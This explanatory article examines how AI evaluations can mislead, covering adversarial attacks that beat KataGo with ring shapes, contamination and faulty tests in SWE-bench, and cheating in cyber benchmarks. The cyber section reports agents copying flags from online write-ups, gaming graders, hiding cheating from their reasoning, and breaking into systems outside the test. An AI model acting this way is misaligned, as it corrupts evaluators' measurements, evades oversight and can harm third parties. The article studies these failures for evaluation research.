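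Other chess networks may do better. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, report that their 270-million-parameter model consistently chose valid moves in positions very different from its training data. This is good evidence against memorization, but playing the model against an opponent that searches for its errors would be a harder test.

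### Rings of stones

These chess models were never strong players, but the best-known search for a weakness found one in KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19, and try to control more of it. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by filling all its *liberties*, the empty points next to it.

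KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and it learned by playing against itself. Before moving, it also searches possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters.

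The first adversary beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked that trick and trained another adversary, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training took. The new adversary also beat the original KataGo, which didn't have the block.

| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary |
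|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97% of 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, explains that the adversary forms a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them, and then surrounds KataGo's stones. This puts a large ring of KataGo's stones in danger, though KataGo has many chances to save it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

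Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so it would be expected to win almost no games against either program.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and other players have since used rings against several more programs.

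### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, at first in 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after another year of training, along with two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the network with a *vision transformer*, in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. Each defended program in the table used 65,536 visits per move and faced an attacker trained against that defence.

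| Defence | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used rings, with variations that hardly matter to a human player. The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the nine-round program, won 81% of games when that program used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Training on rings didn't protect KataGo from unrelated tricks. Another attacker got it to give away two stones where a rule against repeating positions stopped it from recapturing, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

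*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with a network that mixes the two designs. The original adversary succeeded 70% of the time against an ordinary network and 24% of the time against the mixed one. But the test used 24 of the adversary's existing games, so the adversary could not adapt to the new network, and Tseng and colleagues found such attackers fairly easy to defend against.

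### Why a ring goes wrong

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in a LessWrong discussion, *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, so in each layer a point on the board exchanges information mainly with its neighbours. A natural way to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. Suppose four stones in a line have 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties. Adding along the line gives the correct total, 4. If the line closes into a ring, the running total returns to its starting point and the network adds the same liberties again, making 8, then 12, so the group looks much safer than it is.

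Wu, writing on a Go forum as lightvector, in *Ars Technica article about go*, compares this to walking along a group in every direction until each path ends, which never happens on a ring. This heuristic works in over 99.9% of natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

Some evidence supports the explanation. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement consistently disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the inner group stays surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, then differed sharply in a few places in layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the activity in much the same places.

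This locates the problem but doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice. Wu put his confidence in the general account at just over 70%. The vision transformer weakens one part of that account, because it misjudged rings even though it doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The other part, that self-play contains too few rings to learn from, fits all the results so far. A program that trains against itself faces an opponent that misjudges rings in the same way, and so has no reason to build one on purpose.

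### Sampling and searching

A test on sampled inputs estimates an average:

failure rate = Σ p(x) f(x)

where p(x) is how often input x comes up, and f(x) is 1 if the model fails on it and 0 otherwise. An opponent changes p(x) by choosing the inputs. A weakness that contributes almost nothing to the average can then decide nearly every game.

Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings arise in less than 0.1% of natural games. Even at 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 games would have a 37% chance of containing none, and a tester who did see one might blame the loss on bad luck. Using stranger inputs doesn't solve this, because stones scattered over a Go board would seldom form a large ring around a group. Random chess positions, by contrast, exposed the neglect of check because more than half of them involve it.

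An unsuccessful search for weaknesses is evidence only against those that the search could have found. Balogh and Jelasity also tried an older method, in which White plays the moves that the model considers least likely. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, this method succeeded 52% of the time, less often than random moves, while their best opponent succeeded 97% of the time. KataGo's first defence also looked complete until someone trained a new attacker.

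A successful search for failures doesn't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. KataGo is an excellent guide for someone studying a normal game. Average performance is the right measure for that person, but not for anyone whose opponent can choose the inputs and gains from a failure. Such an opponent may not even need to run the search, since Pelrine needed only the records of games that the adversary had already won.

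## SWE-bench Verified: when the answers were in the training data

A computer can generate millions of new chess positions, but writing a realistic programming task and a fair way to grade it takes people a long time. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark, therefore takes its tasks from the public history of open-source software. That history also contains the solutions, which may have been in the models' training data.

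### Real bugs and hidden tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user who finds a bug describes it in an *issue*, and a programmer fixes it with a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The programmer also adds tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. In each task, a model gets the issue and the old code, but not the tests. It succeeds if its own patch passes those tests and doesn't break anything that worked before. The original fix, or *gold patch*, stays in the project's public history, so whoever runs the benchmark must also stop models from looking it up during the test.

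Many of the tests were unfair. In one task, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn complains that a setting called "copy" has no effect. The hidden test accepts a solution only if the program warns that the setting is obsolete, in the exact words the library's developers agreed on in a discussion the model can't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks, three to a task. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of them, including every task that any reviewer seriously objected to, and took the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new benchmark, compared with 16% on the original. OpenAI wanted a reliable score because it used the benchmark to track whether models could act autonomously, one of the risks it monitors. It warned at the time that models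 had probably seen the tasks in training.

### What the engineers found in 2026

The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that the o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable solver.

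In 49 of the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One task involves changing pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests import a function called get_annotation. The issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things that weren't in the issue. The gold patch for a task from the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

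The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for o3. But the 82 faulty tasks alone are 16.4% of the 500. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, had estimated an error rate of 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified* and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Asking models to recite the answers

OpenAI also had reason to suspect memorization. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needs a parameter called edit_only that the issue doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning dated the parameter to about Django 4.1 or 4.2, and Django did add it in 4.1.

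OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. It gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns, GPT-5 could try different prompts and write the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much the answer revealed about the task that wasn't already in the prompt. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

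All three models reproduced gold patches or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks, but the published examples aren't equally convincing. Given only the number of a Django task, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the description, the new pattern for checking usernames and the exact line numbers of the change. None of this can be worked out from the number, so it must have been in the model's training data.

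Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so they were in the old code, which a model receives at the start of the task. The prompt also included the patch's purpose. The example shows that Claude had learned Astropy's code, but it is weak evidence that it had learned the fix.

Given part of an issue about Django's login function querying the database unnecessarily when there is no username, GPT-5.2 answered with the two lines that the gold patch adds. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the lines in the wrong place. The gold patch first checks whether the username was passed under another label, such as "email", and stops only if it wasn't. GPT-5.2's version stops before making that check, so it could reject valid logins on sites that use email addresses. The model had evidently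 seen the fix, but its recalled patch might have failed the tests.

OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall. Its examples therefore show that the models had seen some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores.

### Why the two faults don't cancel out

Strict tests lower a model's score, and memorized answers raise it. The table shows how they interact.

| What the tests do | Sound fix, written independently | Gold patch, recalled | Incomplete fix |
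|---|---|---|---|
| Check what the issue asks for | pass | pass | fail |
| Demand a detail the issue doesn't mention | usually fail | pass | fail |
| Check too little | pass | pass | may pass |

Suppose two models can each fix 90% of bugs without having seen the answers, and nobody can guess what the tests in the 82 faulty tasks require. If the first model has seen no answers, it would solve 90% of the other 418 tasks and score about 75%. If the second has memorized the gold patches for the 82 faulty tasks, it would solve those too and score about 92%. The second model would lead by more than 16 points even though the two are equally skilled. It would also be wrong to conclude from the first model's score that it can't fix a quarter of these bugs.

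A model can guess some of the missing details. One that has learned pylint's naming conventions might come up with get_annotation without having been trained on the patch. It could hardly guess the wording of scikit-learn's warning, so passing that test would be much better evidence of recall.

### The replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. When it probed models for contamination, it had found fewer and milder signs on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch from memory. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

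Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which the company then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task before a researcher made the final judgment, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) were found to be broken. In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. Neither review covered tasks that the filter had passed, so more may be broken.

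Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, so a model can still pass them. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score much above 70%. Lenient testing was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review put the figure at 4.1%. A pass may therefore overstate what a model can do even if it has memorized nothing. The evaluation group METR (2026) found the same problem in SWE-bench Verified when it asked maintainers of three of the 12 projects to review patches written by AI. The maintainers would not have accepted many of the patches that had passed the tests.

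### Five ways to look for training contamination

Questioning a model, as OpenAI did, is one of several ways to check whether it has seen a test. Each can miss contamination or find it where there is none.

| Method | Access it needs | What can cause a false alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for overlapping text | Training data, or the web as a substitute | Common phrases | Paraphrases and translations |
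| Asking the model to complete a partly hidden item | Answers to prompts | Words that are easy to guess | Items the model has learned but doesn't recite |
| Measuring how likely the model finds the exact wording | Probabilities of tokens | Text that is predictable anyway | Small but decisive details |
| Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff | Answers, and dates for the items and the training data | Newer items that are harder | Newer items that repeat old material |
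| Remaking the items | Answers, and people to write new versions | New versions that are harder | New versions that are easier |

*Text overlap* is the most direct method if the training data are available. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found 78.9% of SWE-bench Verified's patches in The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models. Many models could therefore have learned these patches, but the figure doesn't show which ones a particular model has learned.

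Researchers who don't have a model's training data can search the web for the test questions instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the search results along with the answer, which was true of 13.8% of the questions. Sequences this long are unlikely to match by accident, but the method misses lightly edited copies. In a 20-word question, changing only the 8th and 16th words leaves no eight-word sequence intact.

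*Completing a hidden part* needs only a chat window. Reddy M and Karmakar also hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked six models to supply it. On average, the models reproduced it word for word 14.2% of the time. When the researchers hid a word in the question instead, the models got it right 47.4% of the time. The paper compares the 47.4% with the chance of picking the word at random from a whole vocabulary. That baseline is far too low, because any fluent reader can fill many such gaps from context. The models' score on newly written questions would be a fairer baseline.

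Evidence of memorization can look much stronger without a comparison to code outside the benchmark. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could name the right file up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time for code outside the benchmark.

*Likelihood* methods assume that a model assigns unusually high probability to text it was trained on, as some models did with GSM8K. Most commercial models don't provide the probabilities these methods need, and the methods work badly on patches even when the probabilities are available. Wu and colleagues tested four of these methods on open models trained on The Stack v2, where they could check whether a patch was in the training data. The AUROC was about 0.5, no better than guessing. Patches can be very small. One replaces a single "1" with "right", and the methods gave the code almost the same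 score before and after the change.

*Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff* is hardly possible with SWE-bench Verified. Most of its patches date from before 2023, while nearly all the leading models trained on data from 2024 or later. Wu and colleagues therefore look for patches that were still in a project's code when a model's training data ended. They begin by testing whether the model knows the project at all, using snippets of its code in which the missing word is rare and hard to infer. If a model that had never seen the project would complete each snippet with probability P₀, its chance of completing at least k out of n is

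p = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

If P₀ is 0.1, for instance, a model would complete six or more out of 20 by luck only 1.1% of the time. If the model seems to know the project, BenchChecker looks for the patch in the code as it stood at the cutoff. The full method had an AUROC of around 0.9 on the open models.

Wu and colleagues then applied BenchChecker to the public leaderboard as it stood in October 2025. The best entry had solved 78.8% of all 500 tasks, but 74.7% of the 174 it classified as clean. The ten best entries scored between 5.2% and 11.8% lower, in relative terms, on the clean tasks. Wu and colleagues emphasise the larger drops, mostly over 20%, on tasks that should take a programmer one to four hours, but those figures depend on very few tasks. The best entry solved 9 of the 25 clean ones and 10 of the 17 others, a difference that could easily be chance.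 The clean tasks may also be harder for a reason unrelated to contamination, since they come from code that developers later rewrote or removed.

One advantage of *remade items* is that researchers can test the method on models whose training they control. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) reports such a test on models that read both images and text, some deliberately trained on test questions. On altered questions, the contaminated models' scores fell by up to 45.95%, while those of clean models stayed fairly stable. The new versions have to be as hard as the originals, which GSM1k's creators checked with human solvers. For a software bug, a new version needs working code and tests as well as a new question.

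### Anthropic's threshold sweep

Anthropic used several of these ideas in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored far higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on three versions of SWE-bench, and the company wanted to know whether memorization was the reason.

A version of Claude compared every patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model had memorized the answer. Evidence of memorization included identical code that could have been written differently and distinctive comments that matched the original. Claude was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also looked for copied comments.

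Let m be the highest probability that the auditor gave any model's attempt at a task. Anthropic recalculated each model's score at every threshold t:

score(t) = (solved tasks with m ≤ t) / (all tasks with m ≤ t)

At a threshold of t = 1, every task counts, and lower thresholds remove more of the suspicious ones. A threshold of 0.7 removes 8–15% of each benchmark and narrows Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points. The lead remains substantial at every threshold, although the scores become erratic once fewer than about 30 tasks are left.

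The last two columns of the table are calculated as if the lead had narrowed by the full 3.5 points on every benchmark. The final column gives the rest of the lead as a number of tasks.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Lead after filtering, at least | Tasks in that lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 | 41–44 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (731) | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 | 130–141 |
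| SWE-bench Multilingual (297) | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 15–16 |

The sweep shows that Anthropic didn't get its result by choosing a convenient threshold. It also shows that the kind of copying the auditor detects can't account for most of the lead.

Checking the score at several thresholds can't rule out recall that the auditor doesn't recognise. A model may remember which file to change and how the fix works, then write the code in its own way. Suppose it solves ten tasks like this and the auditor gives each a 0.1 probability of memorization. All ten stay in the score at thresholds of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, since moving the threshold doesn't change how the auditor judges each task. Wu and colleagues decided against comparing patches because a model can recall a fix but write it differently, or arrive at the original fix simply by reading the issue. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark,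 reports little similarity between models' successful patches and the originals, but notes that this doesn't prove an absence of memorization.

If Mythos Preview leads Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified only because it recalled solutions without the auditor noticing, it must have recalled at least 41 more of these than Opus 4.6 did. The filter removed between 40 and 75 tasks there, so the auditor would have to miss roughly as many cases as it caught, which is possible. On SWE-Bench Pro, the auditor would have to miss at least 130 cases, though it flagged at most 110. That is harder to believe, so the lead on SWE-Bench Pro is better evidence of a real improvement, at least over Opus 4.6.

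*How good is Mythos?*, an outside analysis, gives some reason for caution. It finds the model furthest ahead of the general trend in AI progress on SWE-Bench Pro, by roughly three months, compared with a month or two on many other benchmarks, and mentions memorization as a possible concern. Anthropic says SWE-Bench Pro's answers have not leaked publicly, but it also reports signs of memorization on all three benchmarks.

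Anthropic calls its filter conservative because it also removes tasks that only the older models may have memorized. But removing those tasks doesn't necessarily shrink Mythos Preview's lead. If one model solves 90 of 100 tasks and another solves 80, removing ten that both solved widens the gap from 10 percentage points to about 11.

Anthropic's graphs also show a sign of memorization. As the filter is loosened and suspicious tasks are included again, the older models' scores fall while Mythos Preview's stays about the same. The company acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder tasks, which the older models couldn't solve on their own. The pattern could also arise without memorization, because harder tasks tend to need longer patches, which give the auditor more text in which to find a match.

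The evidence supports the card's opening claim that memorization "is not a primary explanation" for the improvement, but the closing claim that memorization "does not explain" it is too strong if some of the harder solutions came from memory. Anthropic also points to similar gains on private benchmarks that weren't in any training data. That is better evidence than the sweep because it doesn't depend on recognising when a model is recalling an answer, but outsiders can't check it.

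Some details in the card are inconsistent. One of the older models appears as Sonnet 4.5 in one place and Sonnet 4.6 elsewhere, and SWE-bench Multilingual has 297 tasks in one section and 300 in another. Neither inconsistency affects the comparison with Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% amounts to about 470 of the 500 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 tasks outside OpenAI's list of 82 faulty ones, it must also have solved about 52 of the 82. It may have remembered details that the tests require, or guessed them from each project's conventions, or some of the faults may be less serious than OpenAI's engineers thought. The sweep can't show which explanation is right, because remembering a single function name would leave little for the auditor to find. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish leakage checks, a second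 score on any cleaner subset, and the hidden requirements in its tests. Anthropic provided the first two but made no allowance for faulty tests.

### New chart questions and a missing score

Anthropic used a different method for CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. The company had filtered the images out of the training data, but most of the questions still appeared there with their answers. It remade 100 items by changing the question or the chart, for example by asking for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that memorization had probably contributed little.

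A model that had only stored the original answers would have done much worse on the new questions, so the result rules out pure lookup. Memorization could still have had a smaller effect. For example, if the new questions were six points easier and memory had added four points on the old ones, the models would score two points higher on the new ones. Three models from different companies all improved, which may mean that the new questions were easier. Anthropic aimed for similar difficulty but doesn't report testing it on people. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points could also be chance.

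MMMU-Pro contains questions with images from many academic subjects. Anthropic found a large share of those images in its training data. Few of the questions were easy to remake at the same difficulty, and those few weren't typical of the rest. Anthropic left the benchmark out of the card, which avoids a misleading score but leaves readers without any measure of the model's ability on such questions.

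### Having seen the answer and needing it

Even proof that a model saw an answer doesn't show that its score depended on it. The relevant quantity for each task is

effect of exposure = (chance of solving it after training on the answer) − (chance without that training)

A model that would solve a task 95% of the time anyway can gain at most five points from having seen the answer. Measuring the gain directly would require retraining the model without the answer, which is far too expensive for a frontier model, so researchers sometimes assume its size instead. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination raised MMLU scores by about four points, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and by 0.4, without comparing models' scores on contaminated and clean questions.

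In one of Anthropic's examples, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested a solution before it seemed to recall the gold patch and reproduce its helper functions. The model had memorized the answer, but apparently could solve the problem without it.

Models can also fail despite having seen the answer, if they don't find where the patch belongs. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that the ten best leaderboard entries all failed, although the patches had probably been in the models' training data. In 16 of them, the models changed the wrong part of the code. One task needed a one-line change to a function that looks up the name of a time zone, but the model edited a different function.

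Stronger models should gain less from exposure because there are fewer tasks they can't solve without it. Wu and colleagues' results fit this. When they removed contaminated tasks, scores fell by 42.5% for the leaderboard's 2023 model but by only 5.2% for the least affected model of 2025.

The best evidence that a model needed its memory comes from tasks that are hard to solve without it, such as the Django task with the edit_only parameter. Yet GPT-5.2 seems to have remembered that parameter from Django's release notes, which a human expert on Django might also have read. Such knowledge helps with work on Django but should be of little use on a company's private code, so a model that relies on it should do noticeably worse there than on equally difficult bugs in well-known projects.

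## Cyber evaluations: known flaws, leaked answers and new targets

Like coding benchmarks, tests of hacking ability often reuse problems whose solutions are already public. Both training contamination and solution contamination (finding the answer during the test) can inflate the scores. The source of an answer matters more here than on a coding leaderboard because developers use cyber tests to judge whether a model is dangerous.

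### Forty tasks with published solutions

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks, released between 2022 and 2024, from four hacking competitions. In these capture-the-flag contests, teams attack a deliberately vulnerable program or examine a set of files to recover a secret string, the *flag*. Grading is simple, because a flag is either right or wrong. Each task's difficulty can be measured by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

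Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the seven models tested in 2024, solved 17.5% of the tasks without hints. No model solved a task without hints that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes.

The researchers favoured competitions with detailed published solutions, or *write-ups*. Write-ups make it easier to check a task and divide it into steps, but they also put the method, and sometimes the flag, on the internet. This hardly affected the first results, because nearly all the models' successes were on tasks released after their training data ended. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ran to April 2024. Models trained later may have seen the write-ups in training.

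Scores then rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* by Irregular, a company that tests models for the leading developers. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that by April 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had both solved every task in a subset of 35. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about its strongest models.

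### Answers found during the test

In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, searched its old test logs for cheating. It found four cases in which a model had solved a Cybench task by finding the answer online, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. None of the nine other models compared had succeeded this way. Zhang and colleagues had also allowed network access in 2024 and saw no leaked answers, so this flaw in the test's design evidently began to matter once models were good enough to exploit it.

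Blocking internet access doesn't prevent all solution contamination. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

CVE-Bench, named after the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue of known software flaws, had a different fault. An agent must use a particular flaw to cause a specified effect on a server, such as creating a file or making the server stop responding. The grader checks for the effect but not how the agent caused it. On CAISI's internal 15-task version, several models passed without using the intended flaw, for example by overloading the server. CAISI calls this *grader gaming*. Overloading the server shows that a model can take a poorly protected server offline, but not that it can exploit the intended flaw.

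Hamin and Edelman, who summarized CAISI's review, report that models solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and 4.8% of the CVE-Bench logs. The Cybench figure covers many models, most of which never copied an answer, so it may understate the effect on GPT-5. If GPT-5 had made only one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, three copied answers could have raised its score by up to 7.5 percentage points.

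Guessing was much more common, but it never worked. All 14 models in that part of the review tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, typically by combining words and clues from the task description, and some did so in most of their attempts. Because these guesses all failed, a model that gives the right flag without having obtained it during the test has probably seen it in training.

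### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript records an agent's commands, the responses to them and sometimes the model's written reasoning. CAISI (2025) had three other models read each transcript and rate their confidence that the agent had cheated, from 1 to 10. It counted a case if the average rating was at least 5, and people then checked the successful cases. The reviewing models were more reliable when they knew the intended solution.

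This method can catch an online lookup because the agent has to request a page and receive it, whereas recalling something from training requires no command.

| Source of the solution | What the transcript contains | Can a reviewer detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| A write-up found online | The request and the page | Yes |
| A file left in the test environment | The agent opening the file | Yes, if the reviewer knows the file is a leak |
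| A flag remembered from training | The right flag with no visible source | Usually |
| A method remembered from training | A successful attack | Not unless the model mentions remembering it |
| A method worked out during the test | A successful attack | Often looks the same as a remembered method |

A later audit, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 tasks from four benchmarks, including Cybench. The right flag appeared in 1,056 attempts. In 72.9% of these, the agent had carried out an attack, and in another 10.9% it had worked out the flag by reasoning that people could verify. In the remaining 16.2%, the flag had no adequate support. On Cybench, that share was 31.0%.

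In most of the unsupported cases, 151 in all, the flag was exposed. Recall and outside lookup together accounted for 17. One exposed flag belonged to Robust CBC, the Cybench task that had taken the first human team almost 25 hours. All six models recovered it without carrying out the intended attack, so the human solving time did not indicate what the agents had done.

In another Cybench task, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the system it was supposed to attack and took the flag from the organizers' write-up. In a task from a different benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the file it needed, but it described the challenge as "well-known" and gave the right flag. Since neither agent could reach its target, faulty set-ups may have caused some of the unsupported answers.

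Milner and colleagues look for recall where the flag first appears in the model's reasoning. Of the 127 such flags, human reviewers attributed 115 to derivation and nine to memory. This doesn't establish that recall is rare, because an agent that remembered the method from a write-up and then carried out the attack would normally count as having solved the task. Its success wouldn't show whether it would have found the flaw without the write-up.

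Reading the model's reasoning doesn't solve this problem. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model examined sometimes tried to cheat in AISI's cyber tests. The models often didn't mention this in their reasoning and didn't reliably acknowledge it when asked. If a model's reasoning can omit an action that the log records, it can also omit that the model relied on memory.

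Models can also cheat by trying to get into systems outside the test. When a set-up mistake made one of AISI's tasks impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions an incident in which agents taking a cyber test broke into another organization's systems. OpenAI then gave its models some of the hardest tasks from that test, with decoy systems nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into the decoys in 56% of runs, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did.

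To stop models from looking up answers, CAISI decided to run coding tests offline and to limit cyber tests to approved websites and software packages. It also rewrote unclear rules in its instructions, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. But a real attacker can use the internet, so a test that forbids all research may underestimate what that person could do with the model.

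### Tasks without published answers

A live competition is one way to test a model on tasks it can't have seen. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) describes a system that enters AI agents in live hacking competitions. The agents share one team account but can't see each other's progress, and the system submits only the first right answer to each task, so it has little effect on the contest.

Lee and colleagues tested three models in five competitions from 2025. The success rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench, a public collection of tasks from 2017 to 2023. Contamination may explain part of the gap, but the live tasks may also have been harder. One of the live competitions, SekaiCTF, is a professional-level contest that also supplied tasks for Cybench, while Zhang and colleagues describe the NYU tasks as university-level.

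Lee and colleagues' evidence that agents looked up answers during the test is stronger. When they gave an agent web search, its score on the public benchmark rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 71 attempts to use existing solutions, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag directly. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags.

They also tried to measure recall by telling the agent not to use anything it had learned about the task in training. Successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is weak evidence of contamination, because a model may not be able to ignore what it has learned, the instruction may also discourage it from using legitimate knowledge of security, and chance could account for some of the drop.

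Irregular keeps its tasks private instead. On the hardest of its *Atomic Tasks*, each of which tests a particular skill, models scored near zero until mid-2025 and then reached roughly 60% by late that year. Cybench scores rose sharply over the same months. Models are unlikely to have improved on the private tasks by recalling answers, which suggests that much of the improvement on Cybench was also real. Irregular attributes the gains to better tools and training data as well as better reasoning. Outsiders can't check how closely the tasks resemble public ones.

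Evaluators can also use flaws that became public after a model's training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap was proportionally wider than on the original test, where both models already scored high, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

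This design can rule out recall of a particular flaw if the flaw became public only after training, though not a heuristic learned from older flaws in the same program. But Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during the evaluation and used them in an attack, so its ability there wasn't limited to flaws OpenAI had supplied.

A test can also hide differences between models when they all score near its maximum. Epoch AI attributes some of the confusion about Claude Mythos Preview to this. Mythos Preview's April version was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing attacks, but many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were almost saturated.

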